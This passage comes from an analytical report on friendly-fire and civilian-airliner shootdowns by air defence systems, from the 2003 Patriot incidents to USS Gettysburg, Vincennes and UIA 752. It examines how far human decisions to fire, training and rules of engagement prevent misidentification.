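The pilots knew even less. According to White's father, his son's only warning was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado. White wrote home about avoiding the batteries.

### What might have saved White

The clearest missed chance was the order to make the launchers ready. If the tactical director had first asked which mode the batteries were in, or told them to switch to semi-automatic, the order would not have led to a launch without someone approving the shot. That person might well have approved it, given how confident everyone had become, but would have had a few more seconds to look at the track.

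Those seconds could have mattered, because Riggs's sources say that an operator could call up data showing whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and that the interceptors launched before anyone at the forward battery had checked. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 also changed from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery there had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and that aircraft survived.

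The next day, by the same account, the forward battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Both stories suggest that a sceptical crew could prevent a mistake without any change in the rules, but they are hard to verify because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Riggs's article is also inconsistent about the Tornado. It describes the aircraft as appearing on radar as a cruise missile in one passage and as a ballistic missile in another, and neither description appears in the official British account.

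Narrower classification criteria would have helped only if the radars were really tracking White's aircraft. A false track could in principle have any speed or path. Riggs's sources say this one looked more credible than earlier ones, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery.

The batteries were already connected, and the connection spread the error, so more communication between them would not have helped either. They needed information from outside the Patriot network, such as Jordan's experience of false tracks or an independent warning of missile launches. The U.S. Army lists failures to receive early warning of ballistic missiles among the campaign's problems. If early warning had been dependable, its absence would have given the crews a reason to doubt the track.

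Changing one rule might not have been enough, because the battery had more than one basis for firing. Its mission was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also fire in self-defence at a missile heading for its position. Riggs adds that a battalion could launch without higher approval, though he calls this "weapons free" rather than decentralised control.

The authorities did not settle who was to blame. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this judgement hindsight because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators also found breaches of standard launch procedures, but does not specify which. A Central Command spokeswoman nevertheless told The Washington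 Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The F-16 that fired at a Patriot

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, at the radar, the Associated Press reported. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The aircraft was an F-16CJ, a version built to hunt air defence radars. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* notes that the pilot was reacting to warning indicators in the cockpit.

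The pilot faced much the same problem as the Patriot crews. A radar lock can be a sign of hostile intent, but the warning did not show whose radar it was or whether anyone meant to fire. The case also complicates the criticism that Patriot's missile criteria were too broad. The RAF board wanted the criteria tailored to Iraq's weapons, but the anti-radiation missile that hit this battery was American.

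StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was watching the screen when the radar locked on. The claim is unconfirmed, and the U.S. Army's brief account of the incident in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* does not mention it.

Stricter limits on Patriot launches would not have prevented this incident, because the battery didn't launch anything. Better information about where friendly batteries were might have prevented it, if it was current and reached the pilot. Patriot units were moving into Iraq with the ground forces, so their positions kept changing.

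### Two mistakes in eleven shots, or in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary of its secret report in January 2005. Some of its figures differ from those of the Army and Hawley.

| | Defense Science Board | U.S. Army | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged | 9: eight successes, one probable | 9, all destroyed | 9, all successful |
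| Friendly aircraft shot down | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Friendly-fire incidents counted | 3, including the F-16 | 3, including the F-16 | 2 |
| American batteries | up to 40 | 41 | not given |
| Other coalition batteries | 22 | 13 | not given |

Most of the differences are easy to explain. Hawley leaves out the F-16 because he counts only Patriot launches. The gap between 22 and 13 coalition batteries is harder to explain, but one count may include batteries that were already defending their own countries. An Army general told Stars and Stripes that Iraq had made about 20 missile attacks, some of which Patriot could not engage. That is compatible with nine engagements, because the Defense Science Board counts only missiles that threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend.

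Patriot's record looks worse when measured by engagement than by sortie (a single flight by a single aircraft). Two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, and Hawley cites this rate. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. The Army preferred to stress the nine missiles destroyed.

Both rates are correct, and together they show how a system can be accurate on nearly every flight and still be dangerous to trust. If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile, the campaign would have produced about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly half of the missile symbols crews saw would have been friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board made a similar point with its ratio of 4,000 friendly sorties to each enemy missile engaged.

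The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating methods were largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

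The problem of isolation applies much more to the Tornado case than to the F/A-18 case, where the sites were in contact and agreed with each other.

The U.S. Army said in late 2004 that it had improved the software for identifying, classifying and matching tracks. It had also begun adding satellite radios to give battalions voice and data links with the higher headquarters that held identification and engagement authority. In 2006 the Army tested a larger fire coordination centre at the battalion, modelled loosely on an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. If it worked, the centre would take over the decision to fire from the small crews in the cabins. Hawley, whose team took part in the test, found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent.

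### Taking away the authority to fire

The most drastic response came during the war, after the loss of the F/A-18. The Air Force withdrew all the batteries' engagement authority, even in self-defence, so a battery could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot "out of the fight".

Requiring Air Force approval before a shot would very probably have saved both aircraft. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado would have had to ask an Air Force headquarters that knew British jets were returning to Ali Al Salem. Even if nobody there recognised the track, the minute the crew had to engage it might have run out before an answer came. Near Karbala, the crew would have breached orders by making the launchers ready without Air Force approval for a shot. But the same delay would have protected a real Iraqi missile.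 Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that it needed to stop, so there is no evidence from the war of what harm the restriction might have done.

The exact date the order took effect is unclear. Riggs's sources say the forward battery still had authority to shoot on the day after White's death, so either the order came later or the sources were mistaken.

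According to Hawley, similar restrictions still applied in 2017, and the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. This is hard to reconcile with that year's joint doctrine on delegation and self-defence. The Air Force may have kept the authority in principle and approved some engagements in advance, but Hawley's wording suggests a stricter arrangement.

The public record does not make clear who holds the authority now, though Patriot units have fired in combat since. In January 2022 they engaged two missiles heading for Al Dhafra air base in the United Arab Emirates, according to U.S. Central Command (2022). In June 2025 two batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said about 44 soldiers remained to defend the base, the oldest a 28-year-old captain (The War Zone, *Largest Patriot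 Salvo in U.S. Military History*).

Neither account explains who authorised the launches. At Al Udeid, commanders had expected an attack and moved most people off the base, so they had time to give permission beforehand. The engagement therefore doesn't show whether a Patriot crew surprised by a single track at night, like the one that shot down the Tornado, may still fire in self-defence without asking permission.

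## Whether a human decision to fire prevents mistakes

Requiring a human to decide whether to fire can prevent mistakes, but not reliably. In 2003, a Patriot crew chose to shoot down a British Tornado that the software had labelled as a missile, killing the two airmen. During the same campaign, officers at another battery reportedly checked the flight data on a Navy jet with a similar false label and correctly held fire.

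To stop a bad launch, a person has to notice something the software missed or misjudged. That takes attention, time and usually information the software doesn't have.

### Why crews supervise badly

Hawley doubts that people can supervise a system like Patriot well, even with good intentions. In automatic mode an operator has less to do but more indicators to watch, because a more complex system has more parts that can go wrong. Staying alert for hours while nothing happens is hard mental work, and he thinks it is unrealistic to expect it of anyone. When Major General Vane complained of a day of boredom followed by a minute of panic, Hawley interpreted the panic as the crew scrambling to work out what was going on.

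Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. It means knowing what is in the air, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator who controls each step picks up much of this along the way, while one who only monitors may have to start almost from nothing when the alarm sounds. Hawley cites research showing that operators who only monitor notice faults later and take longer to regain control. They also lose skill over months, and after a long run of correct results, checking the system begins to seem pointless.

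Better training might help, but the Army cut training after the 1991 Gulf War and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Hawley blames a common myth that people need to know less as machines do more. An operator who may have to overrule Patriot needs to understand how the software labels a track and where it tends to go wrong. Before 2003, training concentrated on certifying soldiers for the duty rota, and the Army's board of inquiry criticised its emphasis on "rote drills". Soldiers who have practised only standard attacks may not know what to do with an unusual track, which is the kind the software handles worst.

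Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto fully automated". The same reasoning applies to semi-automatic mode if operators approve every recommendation, because pressing the engage switch then adds a short delay but very little judgement. Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job.

Hawley bases his case on 35 years of work with one system, the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns, and research on automation in fields such as aviation. After the shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team read Hawley's 1992 paper and told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But Hawley admits that researchers are much better at predicting the kinds of error than their number or timing. He gives no figure for how often supervising crews catch a mistake, so we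 can't tell from his account how much worse Patriot would do without supervision.

Nor does he want people to control every step, since he still favours automatic fire against large missile salvoes.

### What the Army changed

Hawley credits the Army with several reforms after 2003. The most important, in his view, was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch and built incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors began teaching soldiers to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts a label. A Patriot crew that saw the same missile symbol today might at least know what evidence to look for, if there were time to check.

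By Hawley's account, the reforms did not make the courses much longer, and most of the new material was added to old curricula. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became very good at managing an air battle. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. More simulator time would not fully solve this, because instructors find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in.

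Hawley was writing in January 2017, and Army training may have improved since then. But the crews in the tests had trained on similar incidents, so the results suggest that knowing about the 2003 mistakes is not enough to prevent new ones.

### The same problem in other systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that Patriot is not an unusually bad design. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven defend wider areas, and six are built mainly to stop ballistic missiles. They also examined the Patriot shootdowns and three cases in which other systems destroyed airliners, including the one that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988.

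For each system, Bode and Watts looked for two rough indicators of how much a person can contribute: how quickly the system can go from detection to firing in automatic mode, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly needs nine or ten, and can engage up to 36 targets at the same time. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target at that speed. Having six seconds to veto an engagement mainly helps an operator who already suspects that something is wrong.

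Bode and Watts describe how the operator's job changed slowly as each software upgrade took over another task. Operators were left with little to do in normal times, which may make it hard to stay alert, and an extremely hard job during an attack, when they may have too much information to process. Bode and Watts think states have come to treat this reduced role as normal without ever openly deciding that it is acceptable.

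For human control to mean anything, they argue, operators must:

- understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses
- understand the situation around them
- be able to question a particular targeting decision instead of simply trusting it

Bode and Watts want international law to require, among other things, that human operators be able to stop an attack. They are partly responding to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose wider aims they support. The campaign had suggested that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and allow an operator to override them. Bode and Watts reply that such limits can fail and that a formal override may be of little use in practice.

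The study has weaknesses as a test of whether people prevent mistakes. Bode and Watts published it with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, though that doesn't make the findings wrong. A bigger weakness is that they chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong. When an operator stops a mistaken launch, there is usually no wreckage and no public inquiry, so a study of disasters will miss these successes. The response times come from open sources such as manufacturers and the press, and describe what systems can do in automatic mode. Bode and Watts acknowledge that secret rules of engagement may keep a system out of that mode.

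A second source of information could make the human role more useful, because it gives the operator some basis for disagreeing with the first. For example, an upgrade to the French Crotale system includes an infrared camera that lets the operator see the object itself. The manufacturer, which has an interest in promoting the camera, says the operator can then tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, a distinction that a radar symbol can't show.

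### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) model mathematically how much of the outcome depends on the person once the software has given its answer.

In one example, software and a human operator both try to distinguish targets from harmless objects that resemble them. Each has a sensitivity, d′, which measures how well it can separate the two groups. A d′ of 2 means that the average target and the average harmless object are two standard deviations apart on whatever that observer measures. Each also has a bias, which is how much evidence it needs before it calls something a target. The operator sees the software's label and some separate evidence. A rational operator needs less of that separate evidence to fire when the label is "target" and more when it isn't.

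The human share of responsibility is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the software's label and Z is whether the weapon fires. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before the label is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In this model, the remaining uncertainty comes only from the operators. Their share of the uncertainty is 0 if they always follow the label and 1 if their decisions are unrelated to it.

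Suppose the system meets 1,000 objects, of which 200 are targets. As in Douer and Meyer's numerical example, avoiding a wrong shot matters two-thirds as much as taking a right one. The software has a d′ of 2, and the operator's separate evidence gives a d′ of 1.

The software labels 193 of the 1,000 objects as targets, and the operator fires at 178 of those and at 7 of the other 807. H(Z) is then about 0.691 bits and H(Z | Y) about 0.135, so the human share is 0.135 / 0.691, or roughly 20 per cent. The table compares this with the software firing alone and with an operator whose separate evidence is as good as the software's.

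| Who decides | Targets fired at, of 200 | Wrong shots, of 800 | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 139 | 54 | 0% |
| Operator with d′ of 1, aided by software | 138 | 47 | 20% |
| Operator with d′ of 2, aided by software | 162 | 35 | 55% |

Adding the weaker operator cuts wrong shots by about a seventh. That operator stops eleven of the software's mistakes but makes about four new ones by firing at harmless objects the software had passed over. The better-informed operator cuts wrong shots by about a third and also hits more targets. Both have the same authority to fire or hold fire, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of their separate information.

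According to Douer and Meyer, the human share falls below 20 per cent once the software is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. The share rises again if the operator's priorities differ greatly from those built into the software. With software three times as sensitive, an operator who requires more than ten times as much evidence as the software is set to require may have a share of 40 to 50 per cent. A crew much more worried than the designers about hitting a friendly jet will therefore rely less on the label.

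The model generously assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the software is, and has evidence independent of the software's. A Patriot crew often looks at the same radar data that produced the label, so its disagreement would usually be worth less than the table suggests.

The model also gives semi-automatic and automatic mode the same score, because in both the operator makes the same choice from the same information. This reasoning holds only if time doesn't matter, and Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they left time out of the model. When an operator has seconds to act, or is looking at another track, the difference between the modes matters a great deal, because only automatic mode fires without approval.

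A high score does not mean that the arrangement is safe, either. An operator who ignored the software and decided by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent and shoot down many friendly aircraft. The formula shows only whether a person affects the outcome, so judging whether that effect is good requires the columns of hits and wrong shots.

Douer and Meyer's model may be of more practical use in arguments about blame. They distinguish the duties an organisation assigns to someone from that person's actual effect on events. An operator may have full legal responsibility for a launch but very little influence over it. They cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The Army board that wanted to reprimand the tactical director after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown may have treated him this way. But the model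 gives an average over many decisions, so it can't settle what an officer should have done in a particular case.

### The Gettysburg fires at its own side's jets

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping defend the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. The Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier, because its crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

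Marine Corps Times reported on the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. The crew of the first jet watched the launch and thought the ship was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them. Both airmen ejected before it exploded and were rescued. The second crew tried to outrun the other missile and were about to eject when its motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

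Most of the systems the cruiser's crew could use to identify the aircraft were working poorly. Link 16, the data network that connects ships and jets, had been getting worse for weeks and was down that evening from about six until just after nine. The strike group had also left repeated IFF faults largely unaddressed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a helicopter landing reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and that the radar on an E-2D surveillance aircraft malfunctioned. The jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown".

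A new team had just taken over in the combat information centre. According to The Washington Times (2025), the team did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. A missing reply therefore seemed to be evidence about the jets, when it may have reflected only the fault in the ship's own equipment. Marine Corps Times reports that investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Hawley describes the same kind of over-trust, though this crew trusted the incoming data, not necessarily a decision made by software.

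The crew could have made up for the bad data if they had known the plan. But the Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of the watch team did not understand when the jets would return or by what route. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis then responded earlier than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The captain was surprised and called his superiors with his concerns. People on the cruiser later believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so any fast object still in the air looked like an enemy.

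In Douer and Meyer's terms, the crew's separate information was worse than useless, because it supported the wrong answer.

The ship had also spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident operating with the carrier group, according to The Aviationist, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, firmly if necessary, when they think a superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that people at several levels missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns. Involving several officers in a decision to fire adds little protection against mistakes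 if they share the same false picture and nobody objects.

### Five minutes without an order to stop

The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to see that something was seriously wrong. At 11:25 p.m. the lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cancel it, hold fire or cease fire.

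This delay shows how weak a human veto can be after launch, but it may not have changed the outcome for the two jets. The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. To prevent the second launch, someone would have had to understand the warning and pass on an order in well under a minute. A hold-fire order might have saved the first aircraft if the ship could still destroy the missile in flight. The longer silence mainly endangered the third jet and anyone else still in the air.

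Investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges. They found that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025. Task & Purpose reports that a Navy official would not say whether other crew members faced discipline over the aircraft lost during the deployment. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and limited practice.

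That admission makes it harder to treat the shootdown as one man's bad decision. If the investigators are right that several pieces of information pointed to friendly aircraft, Hodges should have used his authority to hold fire. But he did not control the supply of refuelling ships and could not fix Link 16 across the whole group.

### What the investigation shows about rules and automation

Investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, so the case is good evidence that a human decision to fire can be wrong, even when a senior officer with a trained staff makes it. It gives little reason to think an automatic mode would have done better, because the software would have depended on the same faulty IFF.

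Aegis's contribution is much less clear. Breaking Defense reports that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, which could mean a recommendation from the software or just symbols on a screen. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but also that the Navy spent $55 million afterwards correcting deficiencies in Aegis. These statements are hard to reconcile with each other and with the list of equipment faults. Investigators may have meant that the crew still had enough information to avoid firing. Neither The Aviationist nor Marine Corps Times explains whether Aegis or a sailor first identified the jets as cruise missiles.

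The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, and its public summary mentions neither rules of engagement nor automation. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post, suggests that the ships were under a red air defence warning and had orders to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. In joint doctrine, weapons free status permits this, but a red warning alone does not. The blogger's account does not come from the investigation and may be based on inside knowledge or guesswork.

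The weapons control status may not have mattered much. The crew believed the jets were cruise missiles, and that belief would have allowed them to fire in self-defence under any status, as the software's label did for the Patriot crew in 2003.

US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules when it fired on the Tornado, but the Gettysburg's investigators judged the captain's decision wrong on the "totality of information". That standard resembles the test in the standing rules of engagement, which require commanders to weigh all the facts known at the time. The judgment suggests that a captain can't justify a shot by citing a threatening symbol alone if other information in the room contradicts it. It is not clear from the Navy's summary or these press accounts whether the investigators also found a formal breach of the rules.

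### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six airmen survived. US Central Command said that day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets by mistake. It did not specify whether the fire came from the ground or from another aircraft, though the phrase suggests a missile battery.

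By the next day, unnamed people familiar with the incident were blaming at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Central Command would not discuss the Kuwaiti jets while it was investigating. A former US fighter pilot thought the crews' survival suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. Images of an F-15E with its tail fins missing fit that explanation.

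The first official statement gave no grounds for blaming AI or an automatic battery. If the later account is right, a pilot in a cockpit fired and may have been close enough to see the target. The pilot could still have acted on a wrong label from a radar operator or a computer on the ground, but the magazine's sources did not claim this.

The former pilot found the incident perplexing. Allied pilots are supposed to send an IFF query and, if they get no friendly answer, identify the aircraft by eye. The former pilot said that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft and that flying without a transponder does not amount to hostile intent. This reading of the rules is American, and Kuwait's may differ. Kuwaiti forces were also tense because Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones, and a drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

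## Civilian aircraft near defended sites and ships

Most of the safeguards that protect a friendly jet give an airliner little protection. An airliner can't send an encrypted IFF reply, and its Mode 3 signal is weak evidence that it is civilian because military aircraft can use that mode too. Its pilots talk to air traffic control on civil frequencies and may never hear a warning on a military one. They have no instrument to warn them of a missile radar lock, and they usually don't know where the batteries are.

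Before take-off an airliner has a flight plan, a departure time and a transponder code from the control tower, and in the air its pilots report to a controller. When missiles destroyed Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020, controllers on the ground knew what each aircraft was, but the people who fired did not.

### What the law protects

The main legal protection for civilian aircraft is Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Governments adopted it in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, and it came into force in 1998. It requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight and, if they intercept one, not to endanger the people on board.

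The article ends with a reservation that it does not change states' rights and obligations under the UN Charter, which include the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Some lawyers conclude from this that a state may shoot down a hijacked airliner that is about to hit a city, while others doubt that the reservation permits this.

The self-defence reservation in Article 3 *bis* does not easily cover a mistaken attack on an airliner. An airliner on a routine flight presents no armed attack to repel, even if it looks hostile on the screen. The American self-defence rules depend on what the commander knew at the time, but Article 3 *bis* binds the state and has no explicit exception for a reasonable belief. A captain could therefore follow the rules of engagement while the state broke the treaty.

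The Chicago Convention also preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by war, so lawyers disagree about how far Article 3 *bis* applies in wartime. The law of armed conflict still requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and defenders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. A crew with one minute to decide can't do much checking, but commanders have far more options weeks earlier, when they decide which radios the crew will have or whether airliners will keep flying past the battery.

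### How the Stark changed the guidance

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not fire at it.

American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement. These emphasised that captains had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and did not have to wait to be shot at, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments to his report.

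A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article describes the revision as clarifying authority that captains already had. But the attack on the Stark had also shown captains the danger of holding fire. A naval order for the region read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

The rules protected unidentified aircraft by requiring a ship to make a positive identification before it declared an aircraft hostile and fired, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Two local instructions weakened this protection for airliners leaving Iran. The task force's directives labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Guidance from 1986 also warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment, so normal behaviour was weak evidence that an airliner was harmless.

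If an aircraft ignored radio calls, ships had orders to try other warnings, such as locking on with a fire-control radar, shooting flares or firing warning shots. The Navy knew that an airliner would not react to the radar lock, because airliners don't normally carry radar warning equipment.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes opened fire on Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz at 10:13 local time. The gun battle was still under way at 10:17, when Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

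The flight was 27 minutes late, so the track did not match the 09:50 departure listed in the civil timetable when the cruiser's identification supervisor checked it. He then queried the aircraft's transponder. His console briefly showed a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The Airbus had no Mode 2 equipment. The supervisor's device did not follow a moving track automatically, so it may still have been pointing at the airport and picked up a military aircraft there. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far.

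Captain Will Rogers told the task force's headquarters that he intended to fire at the aircraft when it was 20 nautical miles away unless it turned away. The headquarters agreed but told him to warn it first. Asking a superior added little protection, because the headquarters had no time to verify the ship's mistaken identification and relied on it. The headquarters staff had civil timetables and air routes in the operations office, but had not plotted them in the room where the commander was following the battle.

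One officer suggested to Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting any radar signals. But as it came closer, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending and gaining speed. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on to him without checking his own readout. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles reached the Airbus 38 seconds later, and everyone on board died.

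The ship's recorded data contradicted most of what the crew believed:

| What members of the crew reported or recalled | What the recordings and other evidence show |
|---|---|
| A military Mode 2 reply | Only Mode 3, code 6760, throughout the flight |
| A descent, to about 7,800 feet by some accounts | A continuous climb to about 13,500 feet |
| A speed of 445 knots, in one account | About 385 knots |
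| A turn away from its route towards an attack position | A normal course inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from the centre |

The large screens in front of the captain made some of these mistakes more likely. They could not show altitude in real time, and they drew the air corridor as a single line, so an aircraft well inside it could look off course. The system had also given the airliner two track numbers in its first minute. A British warship soon used the discarded number for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away, so anyone who called up that number saw the wrong aircraft.

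People took the steps towards launch, so automatic fire was not the cause. One officer repeatedly pressed the engage button while the system was prompting for a choice of weapon.

At least two sailors on USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, thought the same track was a regular Iranian airliner. One recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. A witness also described growing excitement in the Sides's operations room and shouting about a commercial aircraft, but the Vincennes did not receive a clear message about it.

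### What the inquiry decided

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crowe agreed and put most of the blame on Iran, because its boats had started the fight and the airport had let an airliner fly into it. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters, which weakens his claim that Iran was mainly responsible for the danger.

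The two senior commanders disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been "pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crist accepted the medical team's explanation of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure that an attack is coming may unconsciously reject evidence that doesn't fit. This would explain how a sailor could report a descent while his own display showed a climb.

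Crowe also argued that the false F-14 label was not critical, because without it the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He noted that an attacker could fly in an air corridor or use a civil transponder code as camouflage, and that Iranian military aircraft had done both. These points defend Rogers, but they also show how little the airliner's crew could do to prove that it was harmless. If a normal route and a correct code could be tricks, the crew's main remaining option was to answer a radio call that they may not have heard or recognised as meant for them.

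Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. The instruction didn't authorise anyone to fire, but it made the crew suspicious of those tracks from the start, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement for positive identification.

The first official statements repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first described an aircraft diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that when officials released the inquiry, they announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, but no discipline for anyone in the Navy. Crist had censured one person, whose name is redacted, but the Secretary of Defense directed Crist to withdraw the censure, according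 to a US Department of Defense memorandum filed with the report.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterstrike, Iran put its air defences on the highest alert and moved missile units into positions around Tehran. One was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on a single vehicle. At 06:14 its operator fired at a Boeing 737 that had left Tehran's international airport for Kyiv two minutes earlier, killing all 176 people on board.

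Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then blamed the strike on human error. Its accident investigators published a final report in March 2021. Three months later, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) checked Iran's account against public and secret information. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking compensation, so it was not a neutral party. The Canadian team also had no access to the launcher, the military recordings or the operator.

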